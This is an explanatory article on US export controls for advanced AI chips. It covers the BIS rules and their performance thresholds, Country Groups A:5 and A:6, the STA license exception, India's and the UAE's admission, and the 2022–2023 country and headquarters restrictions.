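# US export-control tiers for advanced AI chips and license-free access for allied countries

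## How American export controls classify chips, countries and buyers

American export-control law restricts who outside the United States may receive advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips, the processors that companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run AI models. A company may need a government license to ship such a chip, depending on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the purpose. Some countries, most of them American allies, are on lists whose members can receive many sensitive goods without case-by-case permission. The most favored list is Country Group A:5, which the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined in July 2026.

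The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the export-control rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the act lets Commerce keep a list of controlled goods and require licenses for them, and gives Commerce alone the power to investigate violations and take enforcement action.

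BIS can change the EAR quickly because the 2018 act exempts it from the steps American agencies must usually follow, which are to publish a proposal, collect comments and wait before a rule takes effect. Many of the chip rules are therefore "interim final rules", which BIS puts into effect first and may revise later in response to comments. After the first chip controls of October 2022, one commenter asked for longer lead times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile the equipment and parts that BIS wanted to keep from them.

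BIS controls AI chips for military reasons. It wrote in the same document that advanced chips and supercomputers help states develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design of all of these. BIS added that China seeks the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

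### Why the rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on factories in Taiwan, and a server containing its chips can travel from there to Malaysia or France without passing through the United States. American law still covers it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732*, the step-by-step guide to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a good outside the United States is "subject to the EAR" if it is of American origin, if it is foreign-made but contains more than a set minimum of controlled American content, or if it is the "direct product" of American technology or software.

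The last of these grounds, the foreign direct product rule, matters most for AI chips. It covers goods that a foreign company makes with American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment is itself a product of American technology or software. Chip designers use American design programs and the Taiwanese factories use American machines, so a chip with no American parts can still fall under the EAR. BIS has written a special version of the rule for advanced computing items, meaning AI chips and the servers that contain them, which applies whatever country the goods are going to. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS kept this worldwide reach when it overhauled the chip rules on November 19, 2026.

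An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Germany is subject to the EAR, so its seller must follow the American rules on forbidden buyers and uses, but may need no license.

The rules also apply after a chip's first sale. When a distributor in Singapore sends a server on to Vietnam, the shipment is a "reexport". When a company in Malaysia sells a server to another company there, or puts it to a new use, BIS treats this as an "in-country transfer". Either can require a license, just as an export from the United States can. A foreign company may therefore need American permission to ship, sell or repurpose chips it already has, even if it had no part in the original sale.

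### Four questions about every shipment

*Part 732* lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what other conduct the parties are engaged in, such as financing or freight forwarding in support of weapons proliferation. The exporter compares these facts with ten "general prohibitions". If none of them applies, the shipment can go. If one does, the exporter looks for a license exception, which is a standing permission that BIS has written into the rules. The exporter applies for a license only if no exception fits.

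Exporters may classify their own goods without BIS supervision, but they remain liable for errors. They can also ask BIS for a ruling, which BIS must give.

### What the item is: processing performance and density

The Commerce Control List sorts goods into ten categories and gives each entry a code. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 738*, category 3 holds electronics and category 4 holds computers, so AI chips are classified as 3A090 and the computers built around them as 4A090. Nine other entries have a paragraph ending in ".z" for products, such as encryption equipment, that belong under those entries but contain or match a controlled chip.

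Two numbers decide whether a chip falls under 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines the first, total processing performance (TPP), as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and neural networks consist largely of such steps. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations on their data sheets. TPP is therefore the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. For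 example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

Further rules specify how to calculate a chip's TPP. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. If it has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. Manufacturers often advertise a "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the data, but BIS counts only the lower "dense" speed.

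Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, shows how the calculation works. According to Nvidia's published figures, its fastest version performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 16 bits the speed halves, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises a sparse speed twice as high, but BIS doesn't count it.

With newer chips, the TPP depends on the bit length used to calculate it. The GB300, a later Nvidia product, joins a central processor to two graphics processors. Each graphics processor reaches about 5,000 trillion dense operations a second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 40,000, and about 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, which gives 60,000. The higher TPP counts, so each graphics processor has nearly four times the TPP of an H100.

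The second number is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area, in square millimeters, includes every logic die made with modern "non-planar" transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat. BIS added the density test in 2023 to stop buyers from purchasing a larger number of small data-center chips that together matched a restricted one, according to The National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

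The thresholds below come from the text of 3A090 that BIS published in February 2025. Morrison Foerster's list of BIS's November 2026 changes includes no new performance threshold.

| Classification | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, by power alone | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a, by density | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, middle band of power | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
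| 3A090.b, by density | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100 and the GB300 have TPPs several times the 4,800 threshold, so their density does not affect their classification, but density matters for weaker chips. A data-center chip with a TPP of 3,000 and 400 square millimeters of silicon, for example, has a density of 7.5 and falls under 3A090.a with the most powerful chips. With 800 square millimeters, the same TPP gives a density of 3.75, and the chip falls under 3A090.b. With 2,000 square millimeters, the density is 1.5 and neither classification applies, though a buyer would be paying for five times as much silicon per unit of computing as in the 400-square-millimeter chip.

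A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centers, such as a graphics card for video games, falls outside both classifications if its TPP is below 4,800. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) trusts exporters less where a factory makes chips to someone else's design, because the designer might understate what the chip can do. It presumes that an advanced logic chip from such a factory or from a chip-packaging company is a 3A090.a chip for data centers. Under the 2025 text, the factory can overcome this presumption with a data sheet from a designer that BIS has approved or authorized. It can also certify that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. An approved packaging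 company can make the same certification. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers in certain countries.

### Where it is going: the Country Groups

The EAR contain two country tables, which Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* distinguishes by purpose. Exporters use the Commerce Country Chart to find out whether a good needs a license for a given country. They look up the reason BIS controls the good, and an X beside the country means a license is required. They then use the Country Groups, mainly to see which license exceptions they may use.

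AI chips are controlled mainly for "regional stability", but the entry that covers them, 3A090, names Country Groups directly instead of using the chart. Moving a country between groups can therefore create or remove a license requirement for AI chips, while for most other goods it changes only which license exceptions are available.

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a BIS rule published in the Federal Register in July 2026, removed the UAE from the country group for missile-technology concerns. Missile-related goods for the UAE still needed authorization, though more exceptions became available. But the license requirement for 3A090.b chips depended on the UAE being in that group, so BIS had to write a special provision to keep the requirement for buyers it had not approved.

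The groups appear in a large table with countries in the rows. One country can have marks in several columns, and the group letters do not rank countries.

| Column | What it records |
|---|---|
| A:1 | Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses (except Malta, Russia and Ukraine) |
| A:2 | Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (except Russia) |
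| A:3 | Members of the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons |
| A:4 | Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (except China, Russia and Belarus) |
| A:5 | Countries with the widest use of license exceptions |
| A:6 | Partner countries with narrower use of them |
| B | A long list of countries eligible for certain ordinary exceptions |
| C | Empty |
| D:1 | Countries of concern for national security |
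| D:2 | Countries of concern for nuclear weapons |
| D:3 | Countries of concern for chemical and biological weapons |
| D:4 | Countries of concern for missile technology |
| D:5 | Countries under a US arms embargo |
| E:1 | Countries that the United States regards as supporters of terrorism |
| E:2 | Countries under a unilateral US embargo |

Columns A:1 to A:4 record membership of international bodies, with the exceptions shown. The US government chooses the members of A:5 and A:6, which are not based on a treaty or organization. A:5 began in 2011 as the list of countries for a new license exception, Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). The August 2026 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists 38 countries in A:5 and eight in A:6 (Albania, Cyprus, Israel, Malta, Mexico, Singapore, South Africa and Taiwan).

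BIS draws the D:5 column from the State Department's list of arms-embargoed countries, and the State Department's list prevails where the two differ. A diplomatic decision about weapons sales can therefore change who may buy AI chips.

The next table gives the positions of eleven countries and territories. It combines the August 2026 list with the column positions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

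| Country or territory | A columns | B | D columns | E columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A:1 to A:5 | yes | none | none |
| India | A:1, A:2, A:3, A:5 | yes | none | none |
| UAE | A:5 | yes | none | none |
| Taiwan | A:6 | yes | D:3 | none |
| Israel | A:6 | yes | D:2, D:3, D:4 | none |
| Saudi Arabia | none | yes | D:3, D:4 | none |
| Malaysia | none | yes | none | none |
| Vietnam | none | no | D:1, D:3 | none |
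| Macau | none | no | D:1, D:3, D:4 | none |
| China | none | no | D:1, D:3, D:4, D:5 | none |
| Iran | none | no | D:2 to D:5 | E:1 |

Israel is listed both as a partner in A:6 and as a country of concern in three D columns. Which listing takes precedence depends on the rule. For example, the license requirement for 3A090.b chips covers countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 except those also in A:5 or A:6, so Israel's A:6 listing exempts it despite its D:4 listing. Macau, a Chinese territory, is not in D:5, so the chip rules repeatedly refer to "Macau or" a D:5 country.

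The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also require licenses for individual countries regardless of their group. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, added a license requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of the five is in a D column, and Singapore is in A:6. BIS named them individually because it saw too high a risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere.

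### Who will receive it, and for what use

Some buyers in favorable destinations still need a license. For AI chips, the most important rule about buyers is the headquarters test. A company needs a license for these chips wherever it operates if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese cloud company's German subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese under this test, even though Germany is an A:5 country.

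BIS also restricts buyers by name. It issues denial orders, which take away a person's export privileges, and keeps an Entity List of organizations that exporters need a license to supply. In October 2023 it added 13 Chinese entities to that list for their part in developing advanced chips, The National Law Review reported.

Separate restrictions on use have long covered work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on missiles. The November 2026 rule added one specific to AI, which covers running a data center that gives a company from Macau or a D:5 country access to a large volume of computing power, even if the chips never leave a friendly country. This restriction applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of the intended use, so sellers now have to investigate their customers' customers.

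According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance in *Part 732*, license exceptions can overcome prohibitions based on the item and its destination, but generally not those based on the people involved or their activities.

### No requirement, an exception, or a license

A shipment can lawfully leave in one of three ways. If no license is required, the exporter marks it "no license required" and ships. If a license is required but the shipment qualifies for a license exception, the exporter ships under that exception. Otherwise the exporter applies to BIS for an individual license and waits for a decision.

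Officials and journalists use "license-free" for shipments of the first two kinds. In its UAE rule, for example, BIS promises approved buyers "license-free access" both to goods shipped under STA and to AI chips for which it does not enforce a license requirement. The two kinds differ legally. Where no license requirement exists, the exporter has no special conditions to meet but must still check the buyer and the use. Under an exception, the requirement remains in force, and a shipment that breaks the exception's conditions becomes an unlicensed export. STA, for example, sets conditions on the parties and requires recordkeeping.

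Some exceptions come close to being licenses. BIS created one called Notified Advanced Computing in 2023 for certain less sensitive AI chips. To use it for a shipment to China or another D:5 country, the exporter had to notify the government, which had 25 days to decide whether the shipment could go ahead or needed a license. The ordinary exceptions open to Group B countries, such as the one for shipments of limited value, do not cover 3A090 chips, so membership in Group B does not help a country like Malaysia obtain them.

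When an exporter applies for an individual license, its chances depend partly on the review policy BIS publishes for that kind of case. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the license unless they have a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant gives them a reason to make an exception. In a case-by-case review, they start with no presumption and weigh the particular chip, buyer and use.

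Two countries can thus face the same license requirement but very different chances of approval. Under the October 2023 rules, a Saudi buyer and a Chinese buyer both needed a license for an H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied a presumption of denial to Macau and the D:5 countries, which include China. It applied a presumption of approval to other countries that needed a license, such as Saudi Arabia, as long as the buyer had no headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

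The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also change how it reviews license applications without changing which exports need a license. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exports of those chips to China still required a license.

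## The trusted-country list and its main license exception, 2011–2022

The Obama administration drew up the A:5 list in 2011, before the controls on AI chips existed, because American companies needed individual licenses to send many sensitive goods to close partners, and officials spent their time on applications they routinely approved. President Obama had ordered a review of the whole export-control system in August 2009. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Reform Initiative* (2011), the review found the system too complicated, and so broad that officials could not concentrate on the goods most critical to national security. BIS added that licensing delays gave foreign customers a reason to buy from non-American suppliers.

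BIS responded in June 2011 with License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). It lets exporters send many sensitive goods to low-risk countries without individual licenses, as long as the seller and buyer exchange and keep certain documents. BIS projected that STA would replace more than 3,000 licenses a year. Some commenters said this was only a small part of the agency's low-risk licensing work.

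BIS's December 2010 proposal, the Federal Register's *Export Control Modernization* (2010), was much wider than the final rule and sorted most of the world into three levels. Thirty-seven destinations would have had the broadest access, two more would have received less sensitive goods, and another 125 would have received those goods for civilian use only. In the final rule, BIS dropped the 125, cut the first list to 36 and lengthened the second to eight.

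The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally wrote the two lists into the text of STA. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013) moved them into the Country Group table as new columns, A:5 and A:6, after commenters complained that the regulations contained too many overlapping lists of countries. BIS described this as a change of format only, but it gave the lists names that BIS could use in later rules, including the chip rules of 2023, for purposes unrelated to STA.

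### The four regimes behind columns A:1 to A:4

The regimes are groups of supplier countries that agree by consensus on lists of goods to control. They are not based on treaties, and each government grants or refuses export licenses under its own law.

| Regime | Began | Goods on its lists | Matching American reason for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement (A:1) | 1996 | Conventional arms, and civilian goods with military uses, such as electronics, sensors and lasers | National security |
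| Missile Technology Control Regime (A:2) | 1987 | Missiles, large drones, and their parts and technology | Missile technology |
| Australia Group (A:3) | 1985 | Chemicals, pathogens and the equipment to produce them | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (A:4) | 1975 | Nuclear materials and equipment, and other goods useful for making nuclear weapons | Nuclear nonproliferation |

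The Wassenaar Arrangement has the broadest lists. Its members revise them at a meeting each December, and the United States has committed to controlling everything on them, as the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013) explains. Common lists also protect American exporters, because competitors in other member countries face controls on the same goods.

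Each regime's list supplies many of the goods that BIS restricts under one American "reason for control", the label for why a good is restricted. The main reason for control on AI chips, regional stability, does not correspond to any regime. The United States wrote the 3A090 classification for these chips on its own in 2022. Consensus would have been hard to reach in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia.

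### How BIS chose the countries

Regime membership helped a country get onto the STA list but did not guarantee inclusion. BIS explained in 2011 that it had relied partly on regime membership because it is a key part of how an importing country organizes its own export controls. When commenters questioned the limits on particular countries, BIS answered only that it had set them "for foreign policy reasons". It was slightly more specific in 2013, when it wrote that the governments eligible to receive military goods under STA were NATO allies of the United States or members of several regimes.

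That description fits the countries on the first list. Argentina and Switzerland are outside NATO but belong to all four regimes, while Estonia is in NATO but not in the missile regime. The description does not explain why Ukraine, which belongs to all four regimes, is on neither list. BIS put Albania on the second list two years after it joined NATO, but Montenegro and North Macedonia, which joined later, are on neither. The choice was therefore a political judgment, and no country can qualify simply by meeting a published standard.

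The Bureau of Industry and Security's table of August 2026 gives these members:

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| A:5, in NATO (28) | Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, Croatia, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Türkiye, United Kingdom |
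| A:5, outside NATO (10) | Argentina, Australia, Austria, India, Ireland, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates |
| A:6 (8) | Albania, Cyprus, Israel, Malta, Mexico, Singapore, South Africa, Taiwan |

All 36 original countries are still on the first list, A:5, and only India and the UAE have joined them. India moved there from the second list, which has also lost Hong Kong and gained Cyprus and Mexico.

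### India's admission in 2018

India's move to A:5 began in November 2010, when President Obama and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh committed their countries to closer cooperation on export controls. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Commerce Department Eases Certain Export Controls on India*, two months later BIS took nine Indian organizations off the Entity List and removed India from the country groups for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns. BIS also added India to A:2, the missile regime's column, more than five years before India joined that regime.

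India started on STA's second list in June 2011. In June 2016 the United States recognized it as a "Major Defense Partner", a status meant to ease its purchases of advanced American weapons. India joined the missile regime later that month, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. It remained outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which other countries founded in response to India's 1974 nuclear test.

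BIS moved India to A:5 on August 3, 2018, citing India's defense partnership and its membership in three of the four regimes (Federal Register, 2018). The change took effect immediately and without public comment because BIS treated it as a matter of foreign affairs.

Seven countries already in A:5 also lacked one of the four memberships. Croatia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia did not belong to the missile regime. All seven are NATO allies, though, while India has no defense treaty with the United States. *U.S. Elevates India to Strategic Trade Authorization Tier 1 Status*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, described the existing members as NATO countries and other close allies.

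Because India had not joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, exporters still needed authorization to send it goods controlled for nuclear nonproliferation reasons. STA covers that reason for control in A:5 countries, so India could receive such goods without individual licenses as long as they were not for a prohibited nuclear use. The UAE, which belongs to none of the four regimes, later entered A:5 on narrower terms, with STA open only to buyers that BIS has approved.

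### An STA shipment, step by step

Suppose an American company wants to send military aircraft parts to a Polish firm that maintains the Polish air force's planes. BIS controls such parts for national security and regional stability, and exporting them anywhere except Canada requires a license. The eCFR's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* (section 740.20 of the EAR) sets out the conditions for using STA instead.

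The exporter first checks the reasons for control, because STA is available only if it covers every reason that requires a license for this shipment. For A:5 countries, paragraph (c)(1) covers national security, chemical and biological weapons, nuclear nonproliferation, regional stability, crime control and a small class called "significant items". Poland is in A:5, so STA covers both reasons that apply to the aircraft parts.

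The same parts could not go to Singapore under STA. For A:6 countries, paragraph (c)(2) covers only goods for which national security is the sole applicable reason for control, and it excludes the more sensitive of those goods. BIS based these exclusions closely on the Wassenaar Arrangement's "Sensitive List".

In 2011, an exporter with about 100 licenses for equipment it sold mainly to Taiwan, Singapore, China and Israel told BIS that it was losing business to competitors. It said that similar parts made in South Korea could get a license in one or two weeks. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel were all on the second STA list, but the narrower paragraph for that list did not cover the equipment, which BIS controlled because of chemical and biological weapons. BIS declined to change this, again citing foreign policy.

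For military goods, the ultimate user must also be the U.S. government or an A:5 government, unless the United States has authorized a different end use. Every buyer and recipient must have appeared on an earlier license or similar approval from the Commerce or State Department. The Polish repair firm qualifies if it has such a record, because the parts will go to the Polish air force. A company new to the trade needs an ordinary license first.

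Next comes the paperwork. The exporter gives the Polish firm the classification number of each part, and the firm may rely on that number unless it knows it to be wrong. Before anything ships, the firm signs a statement in which it:

- acknowledges that the parts will arrive under STA and that it has received their classification
- accepts that certain other exceptions will not be available for sending them on
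- agrees to obtain the same kind of statement from the next recipient if it uses STA itself
- promises not to send the parts to any destination, user or use that the EAR prohibit
- agrees to give the US government its records of the transaction

Because these are military goods, the firm also confirms the limits on who may ultimately use them and agrees to an inspection by US officials. A government agency in an A:5 or A:6 country does not have to sign.

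One signed statement can cover many shipments of the same goods between the same parties. For each shipment, the exporter must still notify the buyer in writing that the goods are being shipped under STA, and must keep a log showing which statement covers the shipment. The exporter also enters the STA code in the government's electronic export-filing system. BIS treats that entry as a declaration that the shipment meets all the conditions, and a false declaration can bring penalties.

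BIS does not review the transaction before the goods leave. It relies on the exporter to apply the rules correctly, and investigators rely on the documents to trace the goods afterward.

### What the buyer may do with the goods

Goods that arrive under STA remain subject to American export controls. The Polish firm can send the parts to an eligible user in another A:5 country under STA if it repeats the paperwork, or it can apply to BIS for a license. It may not use the two main provisions of another exception, Additional Permissive Reexports, which allows companies in some allied countries to reexport American goods without a BIS license.

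BIS barred the use of that exception for two reasons. One part would have let goods leave the group of trusted countries. The other part mostly allowed shipments within the group but didn't require notice to the next recipient, who might have passed the goods on without knowing that STA's limits applied.

The limits on military goods last even longer. If the Polish firm builds an American military part into a larger product, that product must still end up with an eligible government or have other authorization, even if it contains too little American content for the EAR to cover the product as a whole.

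Several commenters objected to these safeguards in 2011. One argued that if the destinations were low-risk, BIS should not need signed promises from buyers there. Others warned that foreign customers often refuse to acknowledge American jurisdiction over goods they have bought. BIS kept the signed statement because it regarded the trusted countries as a closed group, and a buyer who did not know that goods had arrived under STA could easily send them outside it.

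### Goods that STA never covers

Some goods are too sensitive to export under STA, even to Germany or Japan. These include encryption products, covert listening devices, many dangerous pathogens and toxins, most firearms, equipment for torture or execution, and the most advanced jet-engine technology.

BIS has both narrowed and expanded what STA covers. In 2011 it said that image intensifiers and most of the infrared detectors in the same classification could go to the 36 countries under STA, but the current text excludes that entire classification. It also said in 2011 that it had no discretion to include anything controlled for missile reasons, but STA now covers exports to A:5 countries of drones that cannot carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers.

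Like most license exceptions, STA does not override restrictions on particular buyers and uses, so a German company on the Entity List is still restricted even though Germany is in A:5.

### Why STA matters little for AI chips

Until October 2022, the regulations had no 3A090 classification, and A:5 had no particular connection with AI chips. BIS then created the chip controls separately from STA. The eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* lists the only exceptions exporters may use for buyers covered by the main chip restrictions. As of July 9, 2026, shortly before the UAE's admission, that list included exceptions for government use, replacement parts and certain less powerful chips, but not STA.

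The closed list applies to shipments to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6, and to companies covered by the headquarters test. An exporter therefore cannot use STA to send an H100 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany, although it could use STA to send many other controlled goods to a German-owned company there.

If the German-owned company wants the H100, the closed list does not apply. STA could in principle cover the chip, since paragraph (c)(1) includes regional stability. But BIS has never enforced a license requirement on an ordinary sale of this kind, so the exporter does not need an exception. In A:6 countries, STA would not help even if a license were required for regional stability reasons, because paragraph (c)(2) covers only national security.

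For AI chips, A:5 matters mainly because it can remove a license requirement that would otherwise apply to a country. Most members do not need this. Germany and Japan are in none of the D groups, and the main chip restrictions would not reach ordinary buyers there even without A:5. The list matters for a country that the United States has marked as a concern but wants to treat as a partner. STA is a separate benefit that helps such a country with other goods, such as the aircraft parts in the Polish example.

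## From a China ban to a country map, 2022–2024

In late August 2022, the US government told Nvidia and AMD that they would need licenses to send certain AI chips to China. Officials told Nvidia the requirement would address the risk of Chinese military use, according to Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries*. On October 7, BIS followed these notices with a rule that applied to all exporters, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*.

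The October 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the 3A090 and 4A090 classifications and required a license to send the chips and computers they cover to China, including Hong Kong. BIS later added Macau. The same rule imposed license requirements on goods for supercomputers and chip factories in China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). It aimed to limit China's access to advanced chips with military uses, whether imported or made in China, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022).

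Although the controls were aimed at military use, civilian buyers in China needed licenses too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later explained that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian industry and the armed forces share technology, made it hard to tell which purchases were only for civilian use. One commenter objected that Chinese weapons rely mostly on older chips. BIS accepted that some weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do need them.

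The rule also reflected a change in US goals. Jake Sullivan, the National Security Advisor, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country should keep "as large a lead as possible". A commenter quoted him to BIS and argued that the United States would struggle to keep such a lead if it acted alone and alienated its allies. Elsewhere in its replies to comments, BIS said it would propose the chip controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

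### Why BIS looked beyond China

The 2022 license requirement depended on a chip's destination. A Chinese company could avoid it by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary, or a trader in a third country could buy them and resell them to China. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited "credible open source reporting" that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China that contained them. BIS also wanted to close routes through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties" to China. It did not name the companies or estimate how many chips they had obtained.

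BIS was also concerned about chips that fell just outside the controls. The 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers by slowing the connections of the A100 and H100. BIS found that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones. In October 2023 it dropped the connection-speed test and added the density test.

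BIS had begun to restrict sales outside China before it published that rule. In the quarter ending in July 2023, the US government told Nvidia that it needed licenses to sell some A100 and H100 products to certain customers and regions, including some Middle Eastern countries. Arab News reported that Nvidia did not say which countries or why. Countries other than the United States, China and Taiwan together provided about 14 percent of Nvidia's sales that quarter.

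BIS released the new rule on October 17, 2023, and most of it took effect on November 17. But on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately to its data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

### Which countries needed a license

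The October 2023 rule required a license to send 3A090 and 4A090 items, and the related ".z" products, to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. This extended the requirement to more than 40 additional countries, according to a later update of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS updated public information page on export controls* (2022).

The following table shows how the rule applies to an H100 when the buyer has no headquarters or parent company in Macau or a D:5 country and no other restriction on buyers or uses applies.

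| Country's position | Examples | License requirement for an H100 | How BIS reviewed applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| In D:5 but not A:5 or A:6, or Macau | China | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| In D:1 or D:4, but not D:5, A:5 or A:6 (except Macau) | Saudi Arabia, UAE, Vietnam | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| In D:1, D:4 or D:5, and also in A:5 or A:6 | Israel | No | No application needed |
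| Not in D:1, D:4 or D:5 | Germany (A:5), Taiwan (A:6), Malaysia (neither) | No | No application needed |

Most countries belong in the last row. Under this rule, a distributor could send H100s to a data center in Malaysia or Germany without a license. Neither shipment needed a license exception, because no license requirement applied. Malaysia did not have to be a trusted ally, so license-free access to AI chips was never limited to the countries in A:5.

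BIS used the foreign direct product rule to apply the same country-based restrictions to chips made abroad. In 2023, the rule's version for AI chips covered a chip made in Taiwan if it was going to a country with a license requirement or to a company covered by the headquarters test. BIS has since extended this version worldwide.

In countries with a license requirement, the buyer's obligations continued after the chips arrived. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that sending an item to another company for repair, storage or destruction is an in-country transfer, because the recipient puts it to a different use. A Saudi data center could therefore need authorization to move its H100 servers to a repair shop in the same city.

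BIS temporarily allowed companies to keep handling chips in these countries for use elsewhere. A factory in Vietnam, for example, could continue to assemble or test servers under a general license valid until the end of 2025. Neither the factory nor the final user could have its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and the servers had to end up in a country without a license requirement.

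### Why the Gulf states needed licenses and Israel did not

BIS used three existing lists, D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the government had compiled for other reasons, instead of drawing up a new list of countries with a high risk of diversion to China. The six Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE) came under the chip rule because they were all in D:4, the missile list, although BIS's stated worry was resale to China.

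Israel was also in D:4, but Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new requirement covered countries including Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam and excluded Israel. Israel was excluded because it was also in A:6. A:6 gave a country much less than A:5 under STA, but either listing removed the license requirement for AI chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave no separate reason for excluding countries in A:5 and A:6. Its approach had the advantage of using lists exporters already knew, but those lists are a poor measure of the risk that chips will reach China. A country can be in D:4 without large AI or trading ties to China, and a country with such ties can be in no D group. Singapore and Malaysia, for example, trade heavily with China but were outside the license requirement in 2023.

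The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) presented the licenses for the Gulf states and other countries with a presumption of approval mainly as a way to see who was buying chips and to help enforcement.

BIS estimated that the changes to license requirements would produce only 200 more applications a year. It had predicted 1,700 a year for the October 2022 rule, and the actual number in the first year was lower.

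### The headquarters test

A country-based requirement could not stop a Chinese company from building a data center in Germany or Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added the headquarters test, which applies if an exporter knows that the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or a D:5 country. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this is the case, so an exporter cannot avoid the test by ignoring obvious signs.

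The test mattered mainly in countries where other buyers needed no license, including those in A:5 and A:6. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider with servers abroad and said it wanted to stop such companies from continuing to train AI models in other countries.

In countries that already had a license requirement, the location of the buyer's headquarters affected the chance of approval. For example, a company in Vietnam with a South Korean parent and one with a Chinese parent would both need licenses to buy H100s, but BIS would presume approval for the first and denial for the second.

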